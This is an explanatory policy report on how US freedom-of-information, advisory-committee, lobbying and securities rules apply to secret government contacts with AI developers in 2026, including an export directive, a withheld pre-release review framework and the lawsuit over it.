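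The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request an agency's records, and the agency normally has 20 working days to answer. It covers the Treasury, the Commerce Department and, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House science office. It does not cover the vice president or the president's closest staff. The public cannot request their records until five years after the president leaves office, or 2034 for Donald Trump. That restriction applies to any notes JD Vance took on his spring call with technology executives, but any notes Scott Bessent took on the same call would be Treasury records, which FOIA covers.

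FOIA has nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified records, and Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. Since the Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* in 2019, a company no longer has to prove that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. It only has to show that it customarily keeps the information private, at least where the government has promised to do the same. Exemption 4 therefore easily covers customer lists and unreleased test scores, but it should not cover an official's objection to a customer, because the company didn't supply it.

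Even when an exemption applies, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected material. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, this duty does not cover material "inextricably intertwined" with exempt portions, and courts can order an agency to produce records it has wrongly withheld.

### Research agreements, threat reports and export files

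Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects, and several such statutes bear on AI models. One lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies. The laboratory must protect the company's confidential information, and it may withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. NIST used these agreements for the consortium of outside organisations it set up alongside the AI Safety Institute in 2024. The texts of CAISI's agreements with the five developers are not public, so it is unclear whether they take the same form. If they do, CAISI could keep a report it wrote about GPT-5.6 in July 2026 from the public until July 2031.

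The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that give officials "cyber threat indicators", which include software vulnerabilities and ways of defeating a security control. Officials may not release these indicators under FOIA and generally may not use them to regulate a company's lawful activities. Companies that use the approved channels are also protected from lawsuits over the sharing.

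It is uncertain whether this act is still in force. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. In August the Senate voted to extend it again to 11 December, but according to Protect Democracy, the House's version of the spending bill omitted the extension. It is unclear which version prevailed, and even the Senate's date is only days away. Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected, but a company that reported a new flaw during a lapse would have no protection. An official said at the launch of Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, that without the act "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

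Export control law requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications and related information unless the secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The department also keeps its "is informed" letters private, although Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that public restrictions often follow them. This secrecy does not bind the company that receives a letter. The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can also request the withheld information. Gregory Meeks, who complained in July about policy being made by private letter, could therefore ask to see Anthropic's letter, but he could not publish confidential parts unless the full committee agreed.

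### Rules that can force disclosure

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when federal officials seek collective advice from a group that they set up or control and that includes people from outside the government. Officials must announce the group's meetings, normally open them to the public and keep minutes, but they can close a session to protect classified or commercial information. *FOIA Cases*, by the privacy group EPIC, reports that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, held no open meetings in its first year. EPIC sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow the act.

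The act does not apply when officials ask several guests for their individual views, as Vance and Bessent seem to have done in the spring. The drafting of the August framework comes closer to what the act covers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a Politico report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent the White House joint feedback. The companies wanted to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Joint advice that changes a government text resembles an advisory committee's work, but a court would ask whether officials had created or controlled the group. Three companies that organised their own reply would probably fall outside the act.

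Companies file lobbying reports every quarter, listing the subjects they lobbied on and the agencies they contacted, but not the officials' names, the dates or what anyone said. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time over three months on lobbying, which chief executives hardly ever do. The law also exempts written information that a company supplies in response to an official's specific request.

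Securities law requires companies to disclose facts that matter to investors. In August 2022 Nvidia told its shareholders about a new licence requirement for its most advanced chips within five days of getting the government's letter. Anthropic had no public shareholders in June 2026, so it had no such duty. Its October filing for a share sale gave figures for Amazon's investment and Anthropic's promised spending on Amazon's cloud, which help outsiders judge Amazon's motives. A company selling shares must also describe the main risks to its business, including government orders, but it does not normally have to name the official who telephoned or the competitor who complained.

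Congress has the most power to obtain secret information. A committee can subpoena documents and question witnesses under oath, and classification alone does not prevent it from seeing information. But the majority normally controls subpoenas, and a letter from individual members has no legal force.

### A chief executive's call to a cabinet secretary

Andy Jassy called Bessent on 11 June about what Amazon's staff had found in Claude Fable 5. The finding was not classified, because the staff had examined a product on public sale, so Jassy could have told a journalist the same thing.

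The call created no record unless somebody wrote one. A requester could ask the Treasury for Bessent's calendar, his phone log and any follow-up emails. The Treasury might release the date and the names but withhold the technical details as Amazon's confidential information. Before releasing those details, it would have to give Amazon a chance to object. It probably would not have to give Anthropic that chance, even though the details concerned Anthropic's model, because Anthropic had not supplied them.

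The 2015 act might apply, since a jailbreak is arguably a way of defeating a security control. But the act is about controls that protect a computer system from intruders, whereas Fable 5's filters mainly protect other people's systems from Fable 5's users. Amazon would not necessarily have helped the government by relying on the act, because if the finding was a cyber threat indicator, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was not allowed to use it to regulate the company. There is no report that Amazon invoked the act or that Anthropic made this argument.

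Disclosure rules would not have revealed the call either. The rules for advisory committees do not cover a single adviser. Jassy is very unlikely to count as a lobbyist, and a quarterly report that listed the Treasury among the agencies Amazon contacted would not give the reason. If officials asked Amazon for its findings in writing, the exemption for requested information would apply to the document, so the dispute over who approached whom also has some legal significance. Amazon might have had to warn investors about a long shutdown at Anthropic, because so much of its recent profit came from that investment, but it would not have had to explain what prompted the shutdown.

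A committee could still have put Jassy and Bessent under oath, but leaks made the call public first.

### How each case became public

The delays below run from the first known contact to the first public account of it.

| Contact | Became public | Delay in days | Who revealed it | Document published | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance's call with chief executives, around 31 March | 10 April | About 10 | Two unnamed people, to CNBC | None | Full list of participants; any promises |
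| CAISI's new testing agreements, announced 5 May | 5 May | Signing dates not public | NIST | An announcement, deleted within a week | The terms |
| Jassy's call to Bessent, 11 June | By 14 June | 3 at most | Unnamed people, to several news organisations | None | Whether officials asked first; which other companies called |
| Export directive, 12 June | 12 June; full text 16 June | 0; 4 | Anthropic; then Bloomberg | The letter | The government's evidence and tests |
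| Request to limit GPT-5.6, by 24 June | 25 June | At least 1 | The Information | OpenAI's announcement and system cards | The request's wording; how officials judged customers |
| Emails to developers about trusted partners, from 25 June | 30 October | 127 | ONCD, in answer to a lawsuit | An index of the emails | The names; any refusals |
| Lifting of the export controls, 30 June | 30 June | 0 | Anthropic and Lutnick | Anthropic's list of promises | What persuaded officials |
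| August framework, dated 31 July | 3 August; some contents 4 August | 3; 4 | A White House official; then unnamed people briefed on it | None | The text |
| Request to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, date unknown | 24 September | Unknown | Politico | None | When officials asked, and about which models |

Only the emails became public through a legal process, and they took far longer to come out than any other disclosure with a known date. Anthropic announced the directive immediately because it had to tell customers why two products were no longer available. In most of the other cases, somebody chose to talk, often somebody with a grievance or a reputation to protect. These accounts came out quickly, but they are partial and sometimes contradict one another, as the versions of Jassy's call do.

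The short delays also make the system look more open than it is, because the table omits any contact that nobody leaked, and there may be many. Officials seldom provided the missing information. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to comment when Bloomberg published the directive, according to News Times (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the department also did not answer questions about its legal authority. Six days after the directive, the government had given no official explanation, according to an article on the Office of Representative Liccardo's website.

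### What system cards and cloud providers disclose

Developers' system cards are the most regular source on government testing, though they cover technical results better than dealings with officials. OpenAI left CAISI's results out of its final GPT-5.6 card, but OpenAI and Anthropic both said that British testers had jailbroken their models. The companies had little to gain from disclosing the jailbreaks, so these reports are more credible than a general statement that the government was satisfied.

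The GPT-5.6 card did not show which safeguards OpenAI had changed at officials' request, and the main safety documents for GPT-6 Astra did not mention the federal review. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's catastrophic risks. A developer could probably comply without giving dates or describing what officials requested.

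Cloud providers disclose even less about the models they resell. Amazon declined to share details of its discussions about Fable 5. Microsoft has described its agreement with CAISI, but that agreement concerns Microsoft's own models. A company that rents Claude through a cloud provider therefore depends on Anthropic, the government or the press to learn that officials are worried about the model. After the directive, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warned of uncertainty for the whole cloud-computing industry.

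Amazon, Google and Microsoft regularly publish how many official demands they receive for customers' data. American law lets them report secret national security orders as a range instead of an exact number. None of the three is known to publish how often it has advised officials about another company's model.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participants. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) gave the agencies 20 working days to respond. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a separate request, the Daily Signal reported.

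Three weeks later, no agency had produced a record. Only ONCD had addressed the substance of the request, and it said it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The group sued on 1 September and asked for an injunction to speed up the response. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

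The White House science office then released 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. In mid-September the group narrowed its request. On 30 October ONCD replied for all four agencies and withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that ONCD did so despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

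ONCD did have to supply an index describing each record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index:

| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
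| 28 emails and letters to developers about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The framework is therefore only seven pages long, too short for much detail. The index is also the best evidence so far of how officials approved customers. Developers submitted confidential customer lists to ONCD, and officials wrote back naming the partners they had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first of these messages is dated the day before OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 preview. In July a White House official had insisted that the scope of a release was entirely up to the companies. That is hard to reconcile with written clearances, unless the official meant only the final release to the public.

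Protect Democracy asked for a document setting out the terms for joining Gold Eagle, but ONCD listed none. The clearinghouse may have no written terms, or the agencies' search may have missed them.

ONCD's grounds for withholding the framework look weak. It cited Exemption 1, which means it treated at least part of the text as classified, and it wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But in August a White House official had conceded that the framework was unclassified, and other officials had shown it to staff from several companies. If the framework was classified then, everyone who saw it needed a security clearance. Officials may have classified it later. The 2009 order permits this even after a FOIA request, if one of the agency's most senior officials directs it.

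Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications, fits the draft order better than the finished framework. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that frequent users of FOIA call the part about deliberations the "withhold it because you want to" exemption. That part protects discussion before a decision, but courts have generally refused to let agencies keep secret the rules they actually apply. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had distributed it widely as policy. The White House shared the framework with outside companies, which weakened any claim that it was an internal document.

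ONCD based its Exemption 3 claim on the 2015 information-sharing act, which protects reports of threats and defences. Customer lists and government procedures don't obviously fit either category. ONCD's Exemption 4 claim is stronger because most companies keep their customer lists private, but it could probably still release the dates of the emails, the agencies that sent them and the number of organisations approved. As of early November, no court ruling on these arguments was known.

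### Letters from Congress

Members of the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and called the directive "a significant new application of export control authorities" (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

On 3 August five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six senior officials and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they asked which officials decide on restrictions, how a company can contest one, and how the government tells an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. The seventh question, the most relevant to informal consultation, was how officials keep a record when they ask a developer to change a model, including when they hint at export controls if it refuses. If an official makes such a request by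 phone and nobody writes it down, there is no record to release under FOIA. Federal law already requires agencies to document important decisions, but outsiders can rarely tell when an official has failed to do so.

Republicans have asked questions too. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Bessent on 5 August about oversight of unreleased models, after the break-in at Hugging Face and an incident involving Anthropic's models, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). None of these letters seems to have received a full public answer. The Democrats' questions will be harder to ignore in January, when their party takes control of the new Congress and can issue subpoenas through its committees.

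### What officials and companies could publish safely

An attacker could use the details of an unrepaired flaw, a working jailbreak, the benchmark's questions or the location of an unreleased model, but not the fact that Jassy phoned Bessent on 11 June. Officials could therefore publish a log of their contacts with companies about a model's security, giving the date, office, company, model and who asked for the conversation. If the subject was an unrepaired flaw, they could delay the entry until the developer had dealt with it.

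Other parts of the government already show that officials can hold private conversations and still tell the public that they took place. In most rule-making proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission, anyone who argues a case to the agency in person must file a summary within two business days. The White House office that reviews regulations lists its meetings with outsiders online. Neither rule covers advice about AI models.

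An official log might discourage warnings, because a cloud provider could hesitate to report a partner's model if the partner would soon read about it. Officials could reduce this problem by waiting a month or two before naming the company. They could also let individual researchers use pseudonyms, as the older system for reporting software flaws does. Secrecy did not protect Amazon for long anyway, and an entry in the log would have shown whether the company volunteered its warning or the government asked for it.

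Test results need more care, but CAISI could publish hacking scores for each major American model after release, as it did for a few in its GLM-5.2 report. It could withhold the method of any attack until the developer had fixed the weakness. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute pointed out that the public currently "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Officials could also publish how many organisations they approved and refused as trusted partners, by sector and broad reason, even if they kept the names secret.

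In a letter to Trump dated 9 September, 28 groups asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that he might withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress, which seldom agree on regulation.

Developers and cloud providers could disclose more without waiting for the government. A developer could add a table to each system card listing which government bodies had access to the model, the dates, whether its safeguards were on, and what changes officials requested. A cloud provider could report each year how many times it had warned officials about another company's model and how many times about its own.
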